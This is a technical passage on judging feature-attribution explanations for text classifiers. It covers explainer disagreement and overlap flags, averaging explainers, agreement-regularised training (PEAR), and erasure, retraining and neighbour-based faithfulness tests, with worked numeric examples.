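Some properties of an explanation do help detect wrong predictions. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) examined explanations made up of enough pixels to guarantee the model's answer. On 500 correctly and 500 incorrectly classified images from each of two datasets, the number of pixels in the explanation detected errors about as well as the model's confidence. Nobody has shown the same for overlap between explainers. A user who only wants to catch wrong predictions can start with the model's confidence, which requires no extra computation.

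Explainers seem to disagree whether or not some of their explanations are unfaithful. Huang and colleagues found disagreement among explainers that did about equally well on erasure tests. They note that Krishna and colleagues found high disagreement among explainers that performed very differently.

Disagreement with another model is the target of the reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*. To compute it, a user explains one prediction with SHAP for several models that all give the same answer, and averages the rank correlations between each pair of explanations:

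$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\bigl(\varphi_i(x), \varphi_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here k is the number of models, φ_i(x) is the explanation for model i, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the score is above 0.7, a user can report the explanation with confidence. If it is between 0.5 and 0.7, the explanation is tentative, and if it is below 0.5, no single explanation should count as definitive.

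The paper tests the score by computing it from four models and checking whether a fifth model's explanation agrees. It agreed in 89.2% of cases when the score was above 0.7 and in 34.1% when it was below 0.5. This large difference shows only that agreement among models predicts agreement with one more model. Four of the five models were built from decision trees, so the fifth was usually similar to some of those used to compute the score. The cut-offs also came from the same validation results, and the paper calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees.

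A low score doesn't indicate an unfaithful explanation. For defendants whom two models both rated high-risk, one model relied most on prior convictions and the other on age. The paper describes both explanations as mathematically correct. It compared models using one explainer on tabular data, so its cut-offs don't apply to the overlap check, which compares the top tokens from different explainers.

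### What a flag is worth

Suppose a team flags explanations with low overlap as unreliable. Of 1,000 explanations, 20% are unreliable. The team flags 60% of those, but also flags 30% of the reliable ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reliable | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the flagged explanations are unreliable, so a flagged explanation is still more likely to be reliable than not. The unreliable share is 12.5% among unflagged explanations, compared with 20% among all explanations.

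Whether this is good enough depends on what the team does next. If they examine flagged explanations more closely, one in three will be unreliable, instead of one in five, so they will do less work to find each unreliable one. This fits the suggestion by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues that analysts investigate further where explainers disagree. If the team discards every flagged explanation, they will lose two reliable explanations for each unreliable one. If they trust all the unflagged explanations, one in eight of those will be unreliable.

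The results get worse when unreliable explanations are rarer. If 5% of explanations were unreliable instead of 20%, the same flag would mark 315 explanations, of which 30 (9.5%) would be unreliable. The results also get worse if low overlap is normal for the model. A threshold that flags 90% of unreliable explanations and 80% of reliable ones would flag 820 of the original 1,000. Of those, 22% would be unreliable, close to the 20% expected from picking explanations at random.

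Researchers often summarise a detector with the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random reliable explanation above a random unreliable one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the flag in the table, the AUROC is (0.60 + 0.70)/2 = 0.65.

These rates are invented. They could make the check look better or worse than it is, since no published study appears to have measured them for overlap between explainers on text.

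### Tests of other warning signals

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tested another way of detecting bad explanations. They trained a detector on explanations that Kernel SHAP produced for simple classifiers of tabular data. They labelled an explanation low-quality if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if a simulated user would have found it implausible.

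The model's confidence was a poor detector of such explanations, with an AUROC of 0.62 on breast cancer data, 0.58 on income data and 0.24 on sleep recordings. An AUROC of 0.24 means that confident predictions tended to have worse explanations, a pattern similar to the low agreement on easy texts in Jukić and colleagues' study. The trained detector scored between 0.67 and 0.99, partly because it received measurements of faithfulness and stability that had also helped determine the labels. The team compared it with four simpler signals, but didn't include overlap between explainers.

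Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had more success with a different kind of uncertainty, measured by how much predictions varied between versions of a model, such as the trees of a random forest. On four tabular datasets, explanations were less stable and less faithful where these predictions varied more. This is consistent with the poor results for confidence, because noisy data can make a model unsure even when all its versions give the same middling probability.

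Their signal also takes only roughly 10 to 100 runs of the model, while LIME alone takes 1,000 to 10,000. An overlap check needs at least two explainers, so it would have to be clearly better to justify the extra computation.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) provides the most encouraging result for disagreement, using networks trained to produce explanations quickly. Disagreement among 20 such networks identified the inputs on which their scores were far from those of a much slower, more exact calculation. So disagreement can detect poor explanations, at least when they are poor approximations of the slow calculation. If that calculation itself described the model wrongly, networks trained to approximate it could agree on the same mistake.

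### The missing study

To test whether low overlap detects unreliable explanations, a team would need several hundred explanations already known to be reliable or unreliable. They would measure the overlap for each text, choose a threshold, and count how many unreliable and how many reliable explanations fall below it.

Deciding which explanations are unreliable is the hardest part. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight measures of faithfulness and argues that the concept doesn't determine which one is right. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explainers on models that read documents, found strong correlations among several faithfulness measures, but two others, infidelity and monotonicity, correlated with none of the rest. Infidelity checks how well an explanation's scores predict how the output changes when the input does. A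 team that labelled explanations using infidelity might reach a different verdict on overlap from a team that used another measure.

Testing on models whose correct explanations are known avoids some of this trouble. For text, researchers can plant shortcuts, which gives them the correct answer at least for the planted tokens. For tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) provides artificial datasets where the correct score of every feature can be calculated for every example. Some of these datasets include interactions between features, which matter because a test without them would produce too few false alarms.

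The team would also have to decide which explanation the flag applies to. If LIME is right about a text and Integrated Gradients is wrong, low overlap is a correct warning about Integrated Gradients but a false alarm about LIME. The team should therefore report the results separately for each explainer. It should also count how often all the explainers gave the same wrong token, since the flag can't detect those cases.

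Overlap also needs a correction for chance. Without it, flagging low overlap may mainly pick out long texts. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of models that detect disease in poultry from sound, criticises agreement scores for omitting this correction.

A fair test would then compare overlap with signals that take less computation. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combines the model's confidence with a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly altered, then calculates how much the AUROC rises when information from the explanation is added. The same calculation for overlap would show whether it adds anything to those two measures.

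A sample of 200 unreliable explanations would be enough, since a measured catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to distinguish a useful flag from a poor one. The team should choose the threshold on some models and test it on others, since agreement can nearly double after a change in training that leaves accuracy almost the same.

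## Does combining explainers or training for agreement help?

When explainers disagree, a user can flag the explanation, merge the explainers' scores into one explanation, or retrain the model so that its explainers agree. Merging helps to the extent that the explainers make different mistakes. Retraining raises agreement, but it is less clear that it makes the explanations more accurate.

### What averaging can do

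Suppose m explainers estimate the same true score for a token. Each has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two explainers have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, and dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

| Explainers averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
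|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.5σ² | 0.75σ² | 0.9σ² |
| 5 | 0.2σ² | 0.6σ² | 0.84σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5σ² | 0.8σ² |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging five explainers reduces the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ². The effect on rankings is modest too. In the earlier example of two tokens with nearly equal scores, a single noisy estimate put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging five explainers with errors of the same size would reduce that to 18% if ρ is 0.5, and to 6% if the errors are independent.

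The formula covers only errors that vary around the true score. If occlusion, LIME and SHAP all give "The" a score of 0.5 because the model reacts to a placeholder, their average is also 0.5.

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) proves a related result that needs no assumption about correlation. The explainers' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their average squared distance from that mean. For example, if a token's true score is 0.3 and two explainers give it 0.2 and 0.5, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. Their mean is 0.35, which has a squared error of 0.0025. Averaging removes the other 0.0225, which comes from the explainers' disagreement.

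So the mean's error is never larger than the explainers' average error, but it can be larger than the best explainer's. If the two explainers gave 0.3 and 0.7 and the first was exactly right, the mean of 0.5 would be less accurate than the first explainer alone. The result also fits poorly with the overlap check, which treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Among groups of explainers with the same average error, the group that disagrees most has the most accurate mean, and a group in perfect agreement gains nothing from averaging.

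Both results assume that each token has one true score, but explainers that define importance differently are not estimating the same score. In the review where "great" and "superb" can each replace the other, "great" has a Shapley value of 0.5 and an occlusion score of 0. The average, 0.25, is neither the word's share of the credit nor the effect of removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between explainers that share settings such as the baseline and the way they alter the input, and the same condition seems reasonable for averaging. Herbinger and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for regions of the data where the definitions give the same answer.

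### Putting scores on one scale

Explainers use different units, so their scores have to be rescaled before they are averaged, and the choice of scale can decide which token ranks first. Suppose LIME gives "superb" an absolute score of 0.60 and "thin" 0.30, leaving 0.10 for the rest of the review. Integrated Gradients gives them 0.10 and 0.25 and spreads the remaining 0.65 over the other tokens, none of which scores above 0.25. Each explainer's scores already sum to one, and "superb" has the higher average (0.35 against 0.275). If the user instead divides each explainer's scores by its highest score, "thin" comes first (0.75 against 0.70). Rieger and Hansen make the scores sum to one, while Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) divide by the maximum in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*.

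Pratama and Tseng had this problem with their credit model. They planned to average SHAP and LIME so that each would offset the other's quirks, but the two explainers ranked their shared features differently. They concluded that the averaged ranking was "not the consensus of anything" and came from the rescaling. They suggest instead taking the union or intersection of the top features with equal weight. This avoids the scale problem, but taking the intersection repeats the overlap check.

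### Choosing the weights

Rieger and Hansen tested two ways of averaging explainers' scores on photographs. The first is the plain mean. The second divides the mean for each part of the image by how much the explainers disagree about that part, so disputed areas count for less. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each image first and measured how quickly the network's output fell. On five networks, the second average beat the best single explainer by 0.1 to 3.4 points, on a scale where single explainers scored 67 to 86. On handwritten digits, neither average clearly beat the best single explainer.

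These scores are less reassuring because the average included Guided Backpropagation, whose pictures hardly change when researchers randomise a network's weights. On one of the five networks, Guided Backpropagation had the highest score of any single explainer. An explanation can evidently score well on this test without depending much on what the network has learned.

Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction. They alter the image at random 50 times and pick the weights that give the combined explanation the lowest infidelity, meaning that its scores best predict how the output changes. They then measure infidelity on 200 new alterations. On all five networks, the plain mean did worse than the best single explainer (by 0.2% to 17%), and the optimised weights did better (by 7% to 13%).

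This is the strongest result for merging explainers, but it partly depends on the choice of test. On one network, the team also removed the most important pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On this test, weights chosen for low infidelity did worse than Guided Backpropagation alone, and weights chosen only to keep the explanation stable under small changes to the image did best.

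Adding more than three explainers barely helped. Infidelity fell from 2.69 with two explainers to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven. Mixing families helped a little. Infidelity was 2.82 with three gradient explainers, 2.92 with three perturbation explainers, and 2.76 with all six. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the explainers may also affect the combination, and they recommend a diverse set.

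A user without a quality measure might weight explainers by how well they agree with each other. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) does this by turning scores into ranks and giving more weight to explainers that agree with the rest. The danger is that an explainer loses weight for disagreeing even when it is right. Suppose three of four explainers choose identical top tokens and the fourth shares none of them. If each explainer's weight is its average overlap with all four, itself included, the fourth's share of the total weight falls from 25% with equal weights to 10%.

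It is easy to choose a set of explainers in which the majority is wrong without meaning to. In Bastings and colleagues' planted-token test on BERT and SST-2, LIME and the plain gradient were nearly always right, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients probably often shared a wrong token. Adding another explainer that works like Integrated Gradients would put the mistaken explainers in the majority.

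Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE by using its importance scores as weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example based on the most similar known examples. For explanations of single predictions, AGREE did at least as well as averaging the ranks on seven of eight datasets. But weighting every feature equally, which ignores the explanations, did at least as well as AGREE on six of the eight. The test also measures whether the scores help the classifier predict labels, not whether they describe the model being explained.

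Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, merge rankings from LIME, SHAP and a rule-based explainer called Anchor, weighting each by its simplicity, stability and faithfulness. They aim only to keep the merged ranking from coming last on any of these criteria. It mostly succeeded, but on one credit dataset it came last or tied for last on faithfulness. SHAP alone was the most stable on all five datasets, and the merged ranking was never significantly more faithful than SHAP or LIME. But each dataset had at most ten explanations, so the tests could have missed real differences.

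Averaging explanations across models is different from combining explainers for one model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages one explanation from each of three models trained on the same data. The average may help someone who uses all three models together, but it can't show what any one of them relied on.

### Training a model so that its explainers agree

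The other response changes the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, call their method PEAR, for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. PEAR adds a term for disagreement between two explainers:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr]$$

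Here E₁ and E₂ are the two explainers' scores for one example, s is their rank correlation and p is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The setting λ controls how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and μ how much ranks count relative to raw scores. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that version would push the explainers apart.)

At each training step, the network makes predictions, the two explainers score the features, and the training program adjusts the network to lower the combined loss. The explainers must be differentiable for this to work, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Ranks are not differentiable because they change in jumps, so they used a smooth approximation.

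They tested small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, they measured how often two explainers put a pair of features in the same order, which random rankings would do half the time. With λ = 0.5, agreement rose from 87% to 96% for the two explainers used in the loss. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the loss, agreement rose from 56% to 79%. If there are no ties, this equals a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.12 to 0.58.

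Training for agreement with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75 lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 79.0% on Bank Marketing, from 81.3% to 80.1% on Electricity and from 84.9% to 83.2% on California Housing. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the loss acceptable as long as the network still beats a linear model, which would be easier to explain. By that standard the loss on California Housing is substantial, because a linear model scores 81.5% and the network lost half of its lead. With the Pearson correlation alone (μ = 0), the network scored 80.3% on that dataset, less than the linear model.

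### The junk-feature test

A network could satisfy the new term by making its explainers agree on nonsense. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, which can't help with prediction. They counted how often at least one random feature appeared in an explainer's top five. If the explainer ranked features at random, there would be at least one in the top five more than 98% of the time.

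| Dataset | LIME, before → after | SHAP, before → after | SmoothGrad, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 30.4% → 25.1% | 17.1% → 12.0% | 43.1% → 0.1% |
| California Housing | 22.6% → 21.2% | 8.7% → 20.4% | 0.3% → 0.9% |
| Electricity | 11.8% → 9.1% | 16.0% → 9.5% | 6.8% → 3.1% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations. The results support this on Bank Marketing and Electricity, where the rate fell for every explainer except Integrated Gradients on Bank Marketing, which was already at zero. But on California Housing the rate rose for five of the six explainers, and for SHAP it more than doubled. SmoothGrad and LIME's large gain in agreement was on the same dataset, so agreement can rise while most explainers get worse at ignoring irrelevant features.

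The test is also fairly easy to pass. It checks whether explainers ignore useless features, but not whether they rank the useful ones correctly. A network can learn chance patterns in random features. If it does, an explainer that highlights those features is describing the network accurately.

PEAR made the networks more nearly linear, which might explain why their explainers agreed more. To test this, the team trained other networks with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. These networks also became more linear, but their explainers hardly agreed more. One possible reason is that the plain gradient can disagree with other explainers even about an exactly linear model.

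### Is the agreement still evidence?

The main objection to PEAR is that agreement stops being an independent check once it is a training target. For example, a network could put a very large weight on a feature whose value hardly varies. The plain gradient would rank that feature first, and so would the version of Integrated Gradients that Schwarzschild and colleagues describe, which averages the gradient along the path. But the feature would account for almost none of the difference between predictions. High agreement between those two explainers after training therefore shows little more than that the training worked.

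Defenders of this training can reply that it changes the model, not the explainers. If the new model is simpler, the explainers may agree because they now describe it correctly. The rise in agreement for explainers outside the loss supports this, as do the junk-feature results on two of the three datasets. Agreement can also rise when training doesn't target it, as it did when Jukić and colleagues tied a model's internal representations to its embeddings.

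*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on text. The researchers trained a language model so that its attention weights matched Integrated Gradients, then removed each explainer's top tokens and measured the drop in predicted probability, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SST film reviews, the training increased the drop for Integrated Gradients from 0.26 to 0.43, but only from 0.19 to 0.22 for random tokens. So Integrated Gradients became better at finding tokens that matter to the model. But the training also included two terms that make the model less sensitive to small input changes, and these may account for much of the gain.

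Both sides could be right, because a retrained model may be easier to explain even though agreement can no longer show that it is. Showing it requires a measure that wasn't used in training. Training for good erasure scores, as in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), likewise rules out erasure scores as evidence. None of these methods helps a user explain decisions that an existing model has already made, because the retrained model may make the same predictions for different reasons.

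An experiment with planted shortcuts could settle the matter for text. A team would train classifiers with and without the agreement term on texts whose labels depend on planted tokens, confirm that both versions use those tokens, and then compare explainers that were not in the loss. Suppose that without the term, two of these explainers share a top token in 500 of 1,000 texts, and the shared token is the planted one in 450. With the term, they share one in 800. If the shared token is the planted one in 760 of those, shared tokens are right 95% of the time instead of 90%, and the defenders are correct. If it is the planted one in only 480, wrong shared tokens rise from 50 to 320, and the objection holds.

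The planted shortcuts should include pairs of tokens that matter only together, since a model trained to make its explainers agree might stop using such combinations. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave open whether people would make better judgements about a model trained this way.

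## Which further checks settle what overlap leaves open?

Overlap compares explanations only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is true of the model. To find that out, a user has to change the text or the model and measure whether the highlighted tokens matter. These tests also have flaws, and sometimes rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Removing the tokens, or keeping only them

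DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two erasure tests that researchers now use widely. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the top tokens. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r)$$

Here r is the set of top tokens, x∖r is the text without them, and f_c is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a high score means the tokens are not sufficient. Some papers also swap the definitions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* has the right formulas, but its prose describes sufficiency as the result of removing the top token and comprehensiveness as the result of removing the context around it.

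The classifier gave the film review sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb ." a probability of 0.93. The other probabilities below are invented.

| Tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| the full stop | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| "superb", "acting", full stop (Integrated Gradients) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
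| "superb", "but", "thin" (LIME) | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

"Superb" scores well on both tests, and the full stop scores badly on both. In the last row, LIME's three tokens score worse than "superb" alone because one of them, "thin", counts against a positive label, so removing it pushes the probability back up. This lowers LIME's score even though it was correct to list "thin" as a token that mattered. Anyone who ranks tokens by absolute score should therefore erase the supporting and opposing tokens separately.

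A single token's comprehensiveness is the same as its occlusion score if both methods remove the token in the same way. The 0.52 for "superb" is its original occlusion score, so it can't count as independent support for occlusion, but sufficiency does add new information.

Neither score means much without a baseline. If the classifier gave an empty text a probability of 0.90, any token would look sufficient. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings. They averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one choice of k. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.19 on comprehensiveness and 0.09 on sufficiency, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random rankings. On e-SNLI, attention scored slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.11 against 0.08) but worse on sufficiency (0.58 against 0.49).

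### When erasure misleads

It is worth running both the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, if only because each can miss an effect that the other shows. When a model needs only one of two words, removing either one doesn't show its effect. In the earlier classifier that needed only one of "great" and "superb", removing "great" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only "great" lowers the output from 1.05 to 1.00, so its sufficiency is an excellent 0.05. The pattern reverses with "not bad", where the model needs both words. Removing "not" destroys the prediction, but so does keeping only "not".

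Text with words erased is also unlike the training data. "The plot is thin but the acting is ." is missing an adjective, and some of the fall to 0.41 may be due to the broken sentence. Deleting random words controls for this only partly, because removing "the" damages the sentence less than removing "superb".

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be on photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, the accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 77% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged images still reached 64%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input and not from lost information.

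Erasure tests also need a model that has learned something. If a classifier gives every text roughly the same probability, removing tokens can't change that probability much. This is why both scores stayed near zero in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, even for the heavily biased plain gradient. The paper suggests using near-zero scores to check the model instead.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It replaces the pixels that an explainer ranks highest in every training and test image with a constant, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A better explainer should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

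"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested removing features and retraining the model on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy held steady with retraining until 75% of the features were gone, but without retraining it soon fell, as if the useless features had mattered. On real photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did far better.

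ROAR has a serious drawback for explaining a particular model, because retraining produces a different one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. Suppose a team deletes "superb" from every film review and retrains. The new classifier can learn from "excellent" and "wonderful" instead, so its accuracy may hardly change, even if the original always relied on "superb". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest removing features in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last of a redundant group is gone.

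ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred explainers' maps of important pixels before running the test. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps remove solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Text might have a similar problem, since deleting a whole phrase probably destroys more than deleting the same number of scattered words. If so, random baselines should match the explanation in both the number of tokens and how they are grouped.

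ROAR also takes a lot of compute, and it evaluates an explainer over a whole dataset. It can help a team choose explainers, but it can't show whether the explanation of a single review is right.

### Five diagnostic tests for text

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared explainers on three datasets and three kinds of model, including BERT. They ran five tests:

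- Human agreement measures how highly an explainer ranks the words that people marked as important.
- Confidence indication measures how well the scores for the different classes predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness measures how fast the model's performance falls as the team masks 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked.
- Rationale consistency compares pairs of models on the same text. Explanations should differ more when the models' internal activations differ more. Some of the models had random, untrained weights, which makes this a relative of the randomisation test.
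- Dataset consistency makes the same comparison between pairs of texts for one model.

The faithfulness test is a form of comprehensiveness, although Atanasova and colleagues call it a "sufficiency estimate". Gradient explainers did best on it, while LIME, occlusion and sampled Shapley values did best at indicating confidence. DeYoung and colleagues had found that LIME did particularly well on erasure. The two teams used different models, and one measured the predicted probability while the other measured performance on the task, which may explain the conflicting results. A user can't assume that the explainer that did best in one study will do best on another model.

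Small settings mattered as much as they did with planted shortcuts. For BERT, Gradient × Input averaged 0.68 to 0.80 across the five tests when the team scored each token by the length of its vector of products. It averaged only 0.31 to 0.43 when they used the mean, which ranks tokens the same way as the sum in the formula given earlier.

These averages hide important details, however. On film reviews with BERT, random scores averaged 0.52, higher than occlusion (0.32) or sampled Shapley values (0.48). The average also includes human agreement, which measures plausibility. The team found that human agreement and faithfulness did not correlate, so someone who wants to know what drove a prediction should look at the faithfulness and rationale results separately.

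### Checking against real examples

An erasure test uses the same method as perturbation explainers, so it may favour them. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. If a test scores explanations by how well they predict the model's output on altered inputs, an explainer fitted to the same altered inputs will score best by definition.

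Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the top features from an explanation, finds the examples in the dataset most similar to the case being explained on those features alone, and checks how often the model gives them the same prediction as that case. If the features separate the model's decisions, most of these predictions should match.

For the diabetes prediction on which four explainers disagreed, AXE with four features and five neighbours gave SHAP 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. This ranking is fragile because, with five neighbours, each step of 0.2 corresponds to a single person.

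The stronger evidence comes from rigged classifiers, which decided by race or sex but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Two perturbation measures, which alter either the important features or the unimportant ones, failed in three and seven of the ten. But the test was unusually easy for AXE because the rigged classifiers decided by one feature alone, so people who matched on that feature nearly always got the same decision.

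AXE can also give a high score to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose nearly every review that mentions a certain director is positive, and the classifier never uses the director's name. Reviews with the name will still mostly get the same prediction, so the name will score well. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, which is weaker than showing that the model used it. Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE only on tables.

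### Why the criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that when the tests conflict, looking for the most accurate one is usually a mistake, because they examine different claims. A list of top tokens could mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. The scores could also be forecasts of how much the output will change, which infidelity tests.

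The paper constructs a model with four features for which these three measures conflict completely. The model's output is rescaled so that the full input scores 1. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Infidelity is the average squared difference between an explanation's scores and those four drops.

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
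|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, but it scores worst on both erasure tests because features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the others. More data would not resolve the conflict, since all nine numbers are correct.

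The choice of test should therefore depend on what the user will do with the explanation. The paper's main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high card use add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed item. A test that removes one factor at a time would be more useful to a rejected applicant looking for errors. But that test would miss two problems that are each enough to cause the same penalty, because fixing only one would leave the penalty in place.

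The same reasoning applies to text. Comprehensiveness is the better measure for someone who wants to know which words would have changed the result if removed, and sufficiency for someone who wants a short extract that can stand in for the whole text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that no single measure is enough for all tasks. It adds utility to faithfulness and plausibility, where utility means whether an explanation helps people reach their goal.

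### A combined procedure

A user can combine overlap with these tests in six steps:

1. Choose explainers from different families. Include at least one that doesn't remove tokens, because erasure will later repeat much of what the perturbation explainers do.
2. Fix k before looking at any results, and report the chance overlap next to the observed overlap.
3. Run each sampling explainer about five times, and keep only the tokens that stay in its top-k set.
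4. Run the explainers on a randomised copy of the model. If the overlap is just as high there, it doesn't come from anything the model learned.
5. Erase the shared tokens, and compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Compare both with random sets of the same size from the same text. If the explainers share few tokens, test each explainer's own set.
6. Test the tokens that pass as possible artifacts, using corpus statistics and word swaps as in the "nobody" example.

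The first four steps show whether the overlap is meaningful, and the fifth shows whether the tokens affected the model's output. Only the last step addresses whether the model should have used them.

A reasonable rule for the fifth step is that tokens pass if their comprehensiveness is higher than that of 95% of random sets. A single token from a very short text can't meet this standard. In a ten-token review, a random token has a 10% chance of ranking first, so the argument has to rely more on the size of the drop. With three tokens there are 120 possible sets, which is enough for a proper comparison and takes 120 runs of the model.

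| Overlap | Erasure | What the user can say |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pass | The prediction depended on these tokens, and several explainers identified them. Whether the tokens are good evidence is still open. |
| High | Fail | The explainers agree, but nothing shows that the prediction depended on these tokens. |
| Low | Pass | The prediction depended on the tokens that passed. Low overlap was a false alarm for the explainer that chose them. |
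| Low | Fail | None of these explanations has support. The prediction itself may still be correct. |

When explainers largely agree on the top tokens but removing those tokens barely changes the prediction, the agreement needs a further check before the user calls it false assurance. If the shared tokens alone are enough to sustain the prediction, the text probably contains other words that can substitute for them. The next check is to remove the shared tokens together with any words of similar meaning. If the prediction then collapses, the explainers were right that the tokens were part of the evidence. If it doesn't, a preference or baseline that the explainers share is the likelier cause of their agreement.

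When overlap is low and every set of top tokens fails, the importance may be spread over too many tokens for any short list to capture, or the model may be responding to something missing from the text. Raising k helps identify the first case. Otherwise, an honest report would give the prediction without an explanation.

### "Superb" again

LIME, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all put "superb" in their top three. These methods come from two families, and Integrated Gradients doesn't remove tokens one at a time. But the review has only ten tokens, so this overlap is too close to chance to count as high.

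Suppose "superb" stays in LIME's top three in all five runs, while "thin" drops out in two. Suppose also that the only top token the explainers share on a randomised copy of the classifier is the full stop. Both results are evidence for "superb", but neither shows that it affected the original classifier's prediction.

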